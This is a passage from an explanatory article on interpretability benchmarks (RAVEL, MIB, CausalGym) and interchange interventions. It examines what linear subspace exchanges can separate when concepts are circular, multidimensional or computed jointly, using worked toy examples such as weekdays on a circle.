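# Curved, multidimensional and jointly encoded concepts in language models, and what linear localisation benchmarks can detect

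## How a benchmark tests whether a method has found a concept

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by examining the numbers it computes in between. A common task is localisation, which means picking out the part of a model's internal state that holds a given piece of information. For example, a language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" must hold something about the continent of Paris in its internal state. For some years, researchers tested the localisation methods they invented on their own choice of data and measures, which made the results hard to compare.

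Benchmarks test different methods on the same tasks. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks about the attributes of entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes part of RAVEL, adds arithmetic and question-answering tasks, and has a public leaderboard. Most of the methods the two benchmarks compare look for a flat region, such as a line or a plane, in the space of the model's internal states.

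### Activations, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer reads from the residual stream, which is the running activation of each token, and adds its own result to it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) note in *CausalGym* that this makes the residual stream a bottleneck. Any information from the input that the model uses in its answer has to be present in some token's residual stream at every layer in between, so the benchmarks mostly search there.

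A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through the origin of that space. Multiplying each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adding the results gives the activation's position along that line. Several directions span a linear subspace, which is a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. Researchers look at directions rather than individual numbers ("neurons") because each neuron tends to help represent several concepts.

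The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, or more loosely to linear subspaces, in activation space. Early evidence came from word vectors in 2013, when "king" minus "queen" was found to be close to "man" minus "woman". But how often such analogies held depended on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, so one counterexample would refute it, whereas the weak form covers only some features, and it is hard to see what could refute that. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about one model, one place in that model, one feature and one dataset. They cite a network that plays the board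 game Othello. A linear classifier reading its activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Anyone who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

A classifier of this kind, called a probe, shows that a concept can be recovered from an activation, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues criticise the literature for often conflating the two. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation, which concerns how activations encode features, and linear accessibility, which concerns whether a linear function can recover them. RAVEL and MIB test whether the model uses a concept by changing an activation and recording the effect on the model's output.

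### One RAVEL test, step by step

The change is an interchange intervention, which uses two prompts. The model completes the base prompt, and the source prompt supplies a replacement value. For example, here is one way to test whether a method has found where the model stores a city's continent.

1. The model reads the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter records the activation at the last token of the city's name, at a chosen layer.
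2. The model reads the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenter records the activation at the same layer and at the last token of "Paris".
3. A featurizer, which is an invertible map supplied by the method, rewrites both activations in new coordinates. The method has already named some of these coordinates as the ones for continent.
4. The experimenter overwrites the continent coordinates of Paris with those of Tokyo and leaves all the others alone.
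5. The inverse of the featurizer turns the edited coordinates back into an ordinary activation. The experimenter puts it in the place of the original one, and the model runs on through its remaining layers and outputs a token.

Without the intervention, the model outputs "Europe". If it now outputs "Asia", the exchanged coordinates encode the continent, and the model uses them. The source prompt contains no question about continents, so the intervention did not just copy over "Asia" as a ready-made answer.

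The benchmark then makes the same exchange in a different base prompt, "People in Paris speak", where the output should not change. If the model still outputs "French", the coordinates encode continent separately from language. If it outputs "Japanese", they encode both, and the method has found something broader than continent.

In an invented example with two-number activations, the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and the method returns (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for continent. The base's position along this direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the source's is 4.6. The exchange moves the base activation 2.0 units along the direction, to (4.2, 2.6). Its position along the perpendicular direction stays at −1.8.

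Huang and colleagues prefer this operation to adding noise or inserting a constant because most possible edits set the model to values that no input produces. An exchange inserts a value that the model computed for a real prompt. This is true only of the exchanged part, so combining Tokyo's continent with everything else about Paris may still create a state that no prompt produces.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

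RAVEL repeats the test across five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, it has 3,552 entities, 150 prompt templates and six attributes (country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent). Huang and colleagues score each method once on entities held out from training and once on held-out prompt templates. They generally keep only prompts that the model already answers correctly.

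Write $A$ for the attribute under test, $F$ for the coordinates that a method has assigned to it, and $A_E$ for the correct value of $A$ for entity $E$. Let $x$ be a base prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, let $x'$ be a source prompt that mentions entity $E'$, and let $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ be the token that the model outputs after the exchange. The Cause score is the share of exchanges that bring in the source entity's value:

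$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F,x,x')=A_{E'}\,\big]$$

The Iso score comes from base prompts $x^*$ that ask for some other attribute $A^*$. It is the share of exchanges that leave the original answer in place, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F,x^*,x')=A^*_{E}\,\big]$$

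Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attributes of the entity type. The Disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A,F)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A,F)+\mathrm{Iso}(A,F)\big]$$

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores, so a method that never altered anything would score about 50%, with an Iso score of 1 and a Cause score near 0. A method has to score above about 50% to do better than making no change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, swapping the whole activation, which changes every attribute at once, scored 40.5% on unseen entities, and the best method they tried scored 60.1%.

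The highest achievable score is also uncertain. Some attributes separate better than others, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how well a given model separates any two. A method can score below 100% because it missed a separation that exists or because the model has none. As a working rule, they favour whichever faithful method separates the attributes more.

### The causal variable track of MIB

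MIB has one track for circuits, meaning the sets of components that carry out a task, and one for causal variables. The causal variable track generalises the RAVEL test by replacing the list of attributes with a high-level causal model. This is a small, explicit algorithm that the language model might be following, with named variables for its intermediate results. For two-digit addition, the causal model adds the ones digits, stores whether there is a carry, and uses the carry when it adds the tens digits. The entrant claims that specific coordinates of a specific activation act as the carry variable.

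To test this, the evaluator intervenes on both models in parallel. Take "17+25=" as the base and "30+47=" as the source (MIB calls it the counterfactual input). The base has a carry and the source has none. If one sets the carry in the causal model to the source's value, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. The evaluator then exchanges the claimed coordinates in the language model and checks whether it outputs 32 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the two agree:

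$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $c$ is the source input and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs. $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the causal model's output on $b$ when the variable $X$ takes its value from $c$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)$ is the language model's output on $b$ when the coordinates $\Pi_X$ take their values from $c$.

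For the same pair of prompts, the expected output depends on which variable is exchanged. In the multiple-choice task, the causal model first computes the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base question, where the letters are A to D, and third in the source question, where they are E, Z, F and L. Replacing the base's position variable with the source's should produce "C", the third letter in the base, while replacing the answer variable should produce "F", the correct letter in the source.

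For cities, MIB keeps three of RAVEL's attributes: country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask for the attribute under test and half ask for another one, so a single accuracy figure now combines RAVEL's Cause and Iso measures. The floor is again about one half, and swapping the full activation gives averages between 45 and 53% across layers. Only one task uses a different measure. In that task, the model must complete a sentence by identifying the indirect object, and MIB reports the mean squared error between the two models' preferences for one name over the other.

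How much a high accuracy means depends on the choice of pairs, as Mueller and colleagues show with their addition task. On pairs chosen to differ in the carry, distributed alignment search (a method described below) seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B. But in those pairs the carry always varied with the tens digit of the answer. On randomly drawn pairs, where the two can vary separately, the method no longer seemed to find the carry, so it had probably located the tens digit instead.

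Entrants to the track upload a trained featurizer, a trained inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). If the featurizer is non-standard, they include Python code to load it. They can also add a script that chooses which token to intervene on in each example. MIB then runs the exchanges on a private test set.

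### The baseline methods

All the baselines go through the same exchange. They differ in how they build the featurizer and in how they choose the coordinates.

The full-vector baseline exchanges the whole activation without transforming it. This shows whether the information is present at that token and layer, but does not separate it from whatever else the activation encodes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the coordinate system so that the new axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most. It uses no information about the concept, so a further step has to select the relevant axes. Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights and kept the axes with large weights. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the axes.

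Binary masking keeps the original coordinates and learns which of them to exchange. Each coordinate gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 0 the edited activation keeps the base's number, at 1 it takes the source's, and in between it mixes the two. Lowering a temperature during training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The training signal is the model's output after the exchange, so training selects coordinates by their causal effect on the output and not only by correlation.

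A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 dictionary entries on Llama2-7B's activations, which have 4,096 numbers each. The entries' coefficients serve as the new coordinates, and MIB uses a mask to select which ones to exchange. An SAE's inverse map is inexact because it reconstructs activations only approximately, so Mueller and colleagues add the base activation's reconstruction error back after the exchange.

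Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to replace a brute-force search over groups of neurons with gradient descent. Its featurizer is an orthogonal matrix, in effect a rotation of activation space, and the concept gets the first $k$ of the rotated coordinates. If the columns of the matrix $U$ are the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the exchange turns the base activation $h_b$ and the source activation $h_s$ into

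$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s-h_b).$$

Everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was in the base. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only $U$, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A,x,x'),\,A_{E'}\big),$$

where $F_A$ stands for the coordinates assigned to attribute $A$, and CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the desired token. In words: find the $k$ directions whose exchange most reliably makes the model answer "Asia".

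This loss contains nothing about leaving other attributes alone. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, adds a second penalty for every other attribute whose answer fails to stay put:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F_A,x^*,x'),\,A^*_{E}\big)$$

The addition raised the Disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on unseen entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen templates. MIB gets a similar effect by training its DAS baseline to match the causal model's output, so any training pair in which the answer should not change already encourages isolation.

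The experimenter sets $k$ beforehand. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally raise Cause and lower Iso, as expected, because DAS becomes the full-vector baseline when $k$ equals the full width. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions, or some 160 out of 4,096. In MIB, $k$ is 16 for the carry and for the position of the answer, an eighth of the residual stream's width for city attributes, and half of it for the answer token. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS, which also learns $k$, using a mask over the rotated coordinates.

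A subspace that passes the test can contain smaller meaningful units. In the original DAS experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a subspace that aligned perfectly with a variable encoding whether one word entails another. But this subspace broke down into representations of the two words' identities. Since the relation can be worked out from those identities, exchanging them together had the same effect as exchanging the relation.

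### Three things that "linear" can mean

Papers in this area use "linear" for several restrictions, some stronger than others, and much of the argument over whether benchmarks are fair to nonlinear methods depends on which restriction is meant.

The narrowest assumption is that a concept occupies a single direction. Each activation then has one number for the concept, and an exchange can only move the activation along one line. This suits a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, or one that varies along a scale.

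A looser restriction is that a concept occupies a linear subspace of $k$ dimensions. DAS makes this assumption when $k$ is greater than 1. The concept's values can lie on a line, in scattered clusters or around a circle within the subspace, and exchanging the whole subspace transfers the value in each case. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional, and give the circular representations of days and months as a two-dimensional example. Evidence that a concept does not lie along a single direction is therefore not by itself evidence against DAS.

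The remaining restriction is that the featurizer must be a rotation. This is a limit on the tool, whereas the other two are claims about the model. A rotation preserves right angles, so the part of the activation that an exchange leaves unchanged is always perpendicular to the exchanged subspace. A general invertible linear map could instead leave a part unchanged that is not perpendicular, and a nonlinear map could follow a curve. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more broadly, as an exchange in a transformed space, and requires only that the transformation be learnable and invertible.

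SAEs fit none of these descriptions neatly, because they have a linear decoder but a nonlinear encoder, which sets negative coefficients to zero. When the experimenter swaps some of the coefficients and holds the reconstruction error fixed, the activation moves by a weighted sum of the corresponding dictionary vectors, so it stays in a flat set that passes through the base activation. Only the weights in that sum depend on a nonlinear computation.

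Mueller and colleagues define a featurizer in MIB as any invertible function, and they list nonlinear features among those the framework supports. They suggest that the carry variable, which none of their baselines found convincingly, might be present in a nonlinear form, and they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. Entrants in the 2025 shared task submitted featurizers with nonlinear components. RAVEL also allows any invertible featurizer. The baselines in both benchmarks, however, are mostly linear. Apart from the SAE, they all either leave the coordinates as they are or rotate them, so the published baseline results mostly compare linear methods, even though the benchmarks can test nonlinear ones too.

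CausalGym, by contrast, builds the narrowest restriction into the test itself by running every exchange in its experiments along one direction. Its 29 tasks cover English grammar. Arora and colleagues argue that one direction should be enough if the linear representation hypothesis holds, because all their features are binary. With one direction, they can also use a probe's weights directly as the direction of the exchange. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe's weights and a displacement of the activation behave differently when the coordinates change, and that equating them requires an extra assumption about distances and angles.

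The results show that a direction can be useful for reading a concept but have little effect when used to change it. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, exchanging along the direction from linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, scored 0.27 on CausalGym's measure of causal effect (a log odds-ratio, where 0 means no effect). The difference between the two class averages scored 2.91, and DAS scored 9.95. Part of DAS's lead came from its flexibility. As a control, Arora and colleagues also trained each method to produce arbitrary outputs. After they adjusted for success on this control, DAS fell to 2.48, below the ordinary linear probe, which led with 3.79.

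Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to rank SAEs against one another. Its version of RAVEL exchanges whichever SAE coefficients a trained mask selects. PCA serves as a baseline, and multi-task DAS, trained together with a mask, serves as an upper reference at 0.87. That figure is not comparable with the 60 to 66% that Huang and colleagues reported for multi-task DAS, because *SAEBench* uses only two entity types with three attributes each, and selects the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. *SAEBench* also leaves out the reconstruction error that MIB adds back, because including it frequently lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. An SAE can therefore score differently on *SAEBench* and MIB for reasons unrelated to the concepts it has learned.

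## What exchanging a linear subspace can and cannot separate

An exchange replaces everything inside one linear subspace with the source's values and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Whether this isolates a concept depends mostly on what else the model encodes in the same subspace, and much less on whether the concept's values form a line, a circle or some other shape. The hand-worked examples below show why, using invented activations of two or three numbers rather than measurements of a model.

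### Weekdays on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that some language models place the days of the week roughly in a circle. Suppose a model places them at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further on. Monday is then at (1, 0), Wednesday (102.9°) at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

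If Monday is the base and Wednesday is the source, exchanging either coordinate alone ($k=1$) does not produce Wednesday. Exchanging the first gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre of the circle, in a direction halfway between Thursday and Friday. Exchanging the second gives (1, 0.97), which is well outside the circle and nearest to Tuesday.

Choosing a better direction helps with only a few pairs, because no single direction exactly swaps more than three of the 21 pairs of days. For example, the direction from Monday to Wednesday exactly swaps those two days, as well as Sunday with Thursday and Friday with Saturday, because the lines joining the days in each pair are parallel to it.

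*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves a more general result. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Exchanging coordinates eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with those coordinates. With a thin circle, a point can also miss by falling inside, as (−0.22, 0) does.

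Exchanging the whole plane ($k=2$) replaces both of Monday's coordinates with Wednesday's, giving (−0.22, 0.97), which is exactly Wednesday. This works for every pair of days and doesn't rely on the fact that the days form a circle. Circularity alone is therefore a problem for a linear benchmark only if the method is limited to one direction, and the DAS baselines in RAVEL and MIB use far more than two dimensions.

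If DAS fails at $k=1$ and succeeds at $k=2$, the concept probably needs two dimensions, but this doesn't show that it is circular. Seven points for the weekdays, scattered about the plane, would give the same pair of results. So DAS can get a perfect score for locating the weekday subspace without showing how the days are arranged in it.

### Adding a vector is a different operation

Researchers also steer models by adding a fixed vector to an activation, and the circle does cause problems for this method. The vector that takes Monday to Wednesday, (−1.22, 0.97), does not take Wednesday to Friday. Adding it to Wednesday gives about (−1.45, 1.95), which has a radius of 2.4 and an angle of 127°. The nearest day to that point is still Wednesday, and the point is more than twice as far from the centre as any real weekday.

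The vector from Wednesday to Friday is (−0.68, −1.41), which points in a very different direction. "Two days later" therefore requires a different vector for each of the seven days, although a single rotation of the plane by 102.9° works for all of them.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) contrasts the two operations in a toy world. An object has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour, each of which wraps round from its last value to its first. One good representation uses three circles in separate planes, six dimensions in all. A step to the right rotates the first plane by a fixed angle and leaves the other two unchanged. A neural network trained on images of this world instead gave each factor its own axis and represented a step as a shift along that axis, which kept the factors separate but lost the wrapping.

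An exchange avoids the problem because the vector it adds, $UU^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$, depends on the base as well as the source. Steering can get some of the same flexibility if the experimenter knows which day the prompt mentions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) subtracts the average activation for the prompt's own day and adds the average for the target day. This edit preserves the prompt's difference from its day's average, whereas exchanging the plane overwrites the part of that difference that lies inside the plane. DAS may therefore still succeed on a cyclic concept when a fixed steering vector fails.

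### Two attributes in one plane

The circle becomes a real obstacle when its plane also holds a second attribute. For example, the angle could give the day, as before, while the distance from the centre gives the model's confidence about it. This is plausible because Gupta and colleagues found that stated uncertainty mostly changes the radius.

Suppose the base represents Monday with high confidence (radius 1), at (1, 0), and the source represents Wednesday with low confidence (radius 0.5), at (−0.11, 0.49). Exchanging the plane turns the base into a low-confidence Wednesday, which changes the day as intended but also changes the confidence. Exchanging a single line inside the plane usually gives the wrong day and changes the radius too.

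A nonlinear featurizer can separate the day from the certainty by converting each point to polar coordinates, where the angle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents the certainty. The base becomes (1, 0°) and the source becomes (0.5, 102.9°). Replacing only the base's angle with the source's gives (1, 102.9°), which converts back to (−0.22, 0.97) and represents Wednesday with the base's certainty. The map is invertible everywhere except at the centre, where the angle is undefined.

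Suppose a benchmark in the style of RAVEL lists day and confidence as the two attributes, the base and source always differ in both, and the model reads both from this plane alone. With day as the target, exchanging the plane scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, so its Disentangle score is 0.5, the same as that of a method that changes nothing. Exchanging the angle scores 1 on all three measures. The benchmark would therefore correctly rank the polar featurizer above any linear method.

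But the ranking depends on the prompts. If every prompt expressed the same confidence, exchanging the plane would also score 1, and the polar featurizer would show no advantage. The same would happen if the benchmark didn't test confidence, since Iso covers only the attributes on the list. A benchmark can score a method higher for separating two attributes only if it tests both and lets them vary independently.

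The example also shows a limit of the term "irreducible". Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Suppose the angle and the radius vary continuously and independently. The horizontal and vertical coordinates will still generally depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. By this definition the plane holds one irreducible two-dimensional feature, although it carries two unrelated facts that only a nonlinear change of coordinates would separate.

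### A variable computed from two others

Some variables are not encoded separately in an activation because they are combinations of other variables. The standard example is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. For instance, the truth of a simple sentence can be the exclusive-or of whether it contains "not" and whether the claim would be true without the "not". In this example, the first coordinate encodes the presence of "not" and the second encodes the truth of the claim without it, each as +1 for yes and −1 for no.

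- "Paris is in France" is (−1, +1), and it is true.
- "Paris is not in France" is (+1, +1), and it is false.
- "Paris is not in Spain" is (+1, −1), and it is true.
- "Paris is in Spain" is (−1, −1), and it is false.

The true sentences occupy two opposite corners of a square and the false ones occupy the other two. Both groups have their average at the centre, so their averages are equal along every direction. In the terms of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the activation represents negation and the underlying claim linearly, and both are linearly accessible, but their exclusive-or is not.

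The aim in this example is to make the base sentence "Paris is in Spain" true. If the source is "Paris is in France", exchanging the second coordinate works, but it also changes the underlying claim. If the source is "Paris is not in Spain", exchanging the second coordinate does nothing, because the two sentences agree on it. Exchanging the whole plane always brings in the source's truth value, but also its negation and underlying claim. Whenever the truth value changes, either the negation or the underlying claim must have changed, but not both.

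A nonlinear featurizer could instead use negation and truth as its coordinates, which loses no information because together they determine the underlying claim. Exchanging truth while holding negation fixed then flips the underlying claim. The table gives the resulting scores over all pairs of sentences that differ in truth. In the first three rows, later layers compute the truth from negation and the underlying claim. The last row is for a model that has also computed the truth and stored it on a third axis, from which later layers read it.

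| What is exchanged | Cause for truth | Iso for negation | Iso for the underlying claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole plane | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth, with negation held fixed (nonlinear) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate third axis for truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the benchmark lists both negation and the underlying claim, the nonlinear featurizer has the same average Iso score as the plane, and so the same Disentangle score of 0.75. If it lists only negation, the nonlinear featurizer scores 1 and the plane still scores 0.75. The nonlinear featurizer moves all of the entanglement onto the underlying claim rather than removing it, so it scores higher than the plane only when the benchmark doesn't test that claim.

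With the third axis, a linear exchange scores perfectly, but it creates a combination of properties that no sentence produces. If the exchange makes "Paris is in Spain" true along that axis alone, the resulting activation represents a sentence with no "not", a false underlying claim and a true overall meaning.

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. It stores whether the first pair match, and whether the answer is the same for both pairs. These two values determine whether the second pair match, so one can redescribe the circuit as storing one result per pair. But to change only the first pair's result in the new description, one has to alter both stored values. For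 Geiger and colleagues, whether the circuit really carries out the algorithm in the new description depends on which redescriptions are permitted, and how to choose those is a further question.

Experimenters can sometimes find out whether a model represents a relation separately from the things it relates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this by training a second rotation inside a relation's subspace to look for the identity of one of those things. The second search succeeded in the word-entailment subspace described earlier, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 97 to 98%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* also covers a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. There the second search reached only 50 to 51%, which is chance, so that network had stored the equality of two objects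 separately from what the objects were.

### When a linear exchange isolates a variable

These examples fit one condition: a linear exchange isolates a variable when the variable has a subspace to itself. Write $a$ for the variable's value and $r$ for everything else about the input, and suppose that the activation is

$$h = V_A\,f(a) + V_R\,g(r),$$

where the columns of $V_A$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and all of them are perpendicular to the columns of $V_R$. Exchanging the subspace that $V_A$ spans gives

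$$h_{\text{new}} = V_A\,f(a_s) + V_R\,g(r_b).$$

This is exactly the activation for an input with the source's value of $a$ and everything else from the base. The function $f$ can be anything, so the shape formed by the values does not matter. The plane of day and confidence does not meet the condition because $f$ would have to depend on both attributes, and neither does the exclusive-or, because the sum contains no term for truth.

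*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* gives a similar condition in terms of symmetry groups. The space must split into parts that each change with one factor and no other. A part may have several dimensions, and the factor may move points within it nonlinearly. Whether a representation meets the condition also depends on which factors are listed. In the toy world, a representation that mixes horizontal with vertical position meets it if position counts as one factor, but not if it counts as two. In RAVEL, the list of attributes fixes the factors before any method runs.

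The subspace does not have to line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the example of a two-neuron network that computes whether both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, so each neuron carries a mixture of the two, although each input still has its own direction. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the first input should change the answer to "true". Exchanging the first neuron gives an output of −0.26, which counts as "false". Rotating back by 20° before the exchange gives 0.08, which counts as "true".

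DAS requires the subspaces to be perpendicular because it uses a rotation. Suppose one variable lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Exchanging along (1, 0) adds 0.6 units to the first variable for each unit by which the source differs in the second. Exchanging along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second variable's direction, gives the first variable the right value but shifts the second by 0.6 units for each unit of change in the first. An invertible linear map that is not a rotation could exchange the first variable without either error, so a method can outperform DAS and still be linear.

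If real models store many more features than they have dimensions, as many researchers believe, some features must overlap. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of irreducible features, with only a few active at once, and that each feature lies in its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the rest. If they are right, most features, including the circular ones, overlap only slightly, and exchanging one feature's subspace between inputs transfers only a little of the others.

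The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Leakage does no harm if the model's later layers don't use it. If the model stores a second copy of the variable elsewhere and uses that too, the exchanged subspace has to include both.

### Whether a circle in a plane is "linear"

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and other researchers objected that a circle in a plane is linear in the relevant sense. The final title replaces "Linear" with "One-Dimensionally Linear". In a footnote, Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims and dispute only the first, that every feature lies along a line. The second is that an activation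 is a sum of a few such features.

In an informal note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition he and colleagues there had published conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He argued that the second idea is the important one. It requires that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circle of days can satisfy both requirements. Each day is a ray from the centre, the angle determines which day it is, and the distance along the ray determines how strongly the feature is present.

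Olah preferred this definition for a practical reason. If features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work can carry on with small changes. If they don't add and scale, researchers would have to start over, because they would no longer know how to interpret a model's weights. He also defended the older evidence from probes and steering vectors. Someone looking for one fixed meaning, such as Wednesday, is looking for one ray, which has a single direction even when the whole feature is a circle. He was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

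Olah's definition of linearity does not match what a linear exchange can separate. Seven days at scattered points in a plane, two of them on the same ray, would violate his rule about scaling, since moving outward along that ray would change the day. DAS would still transfer every day perfectly, because the separation condition requires only addition. Conversely, a circle whose radius gives the intensity of the day is linear by Olah's definition, but no exchange of a subspace within its plane can change the day while reliably preserving the intensity. A benchmark that listed intensity as a separate attribute would therefore penalise DAS on a representation that Olah calls linear.

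"Linear representation" has other meanings too, and the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists at least three distinct things that researchers have studied under that name. For judging a benchmark, it is more useful to ask whether each attribute in it has its own subspace than whether the model's features are "linear".

Geiger and colleagues agree with Olah's use of "linear" and describe the circles as multidimensional linear features. They add that, as of 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The lack of known exceptions is weaker evidence than it may seem because, by their own account, many studies, on subjects from arithmetic to syntax, assumed from the start that a linear transformation would reveal the variable if it was there. Researchers who search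 only with linear tools will rarely find an exception.

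## The circle of weekdays and months, and whether models compute with it

The weekday circle is the standard example of a concept that a single direction cannot represent. In a paper first posted in May 2024, Engels and colleagues found the circle in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, and argued that language models use it for calendar arithmetic. Two years later, another group analysed the same kind of arithmetic in a closely related model and found that the model adds ordinary numbers and only then converts the sum into a day or month.

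### When a two-dimensional feature is really two features

Anyone can write two unrelated features side by side and call the pair a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for features that belong together. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a list of numbers to some of the model's inputs, and they say that the feature is active on those inputs. To test it, one rotates the list with a matrix $R$, shifts it by a constant $s$, and cuts the result into two parts:

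$$\begin{pmatrix} a\\ b\end{pmatrix}=Rf+s$$

The feature is reducible if, for some rotation, shift and cut, the distribution $p(a,b)$ over the inputs where the feature is active meets either of two conditions.

- The parts are independent, so $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, and knowing one says nothing about the other. The latitude and longitude of places are the paper's example.
- The distribution is a mixture, $p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, whose two terms never overlap. On a share $w$ of the inputs, $b$ stays at zero and only $a$ varies. An example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, since a dog has only one.

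If no choice satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces each with a matter of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts that any rotation can achieve:

$$S(f)=\min_{R}\, I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. On a circle, knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions. This is true however the axes are rotated, so the separability index stays high. The index is zero for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. Despite the name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. Engels and colleagues estimated the index for two-dimensional features by trying 1,000 angles.

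The mixture index is the largest share of points that a thin straight band can catch:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\ \Pr\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

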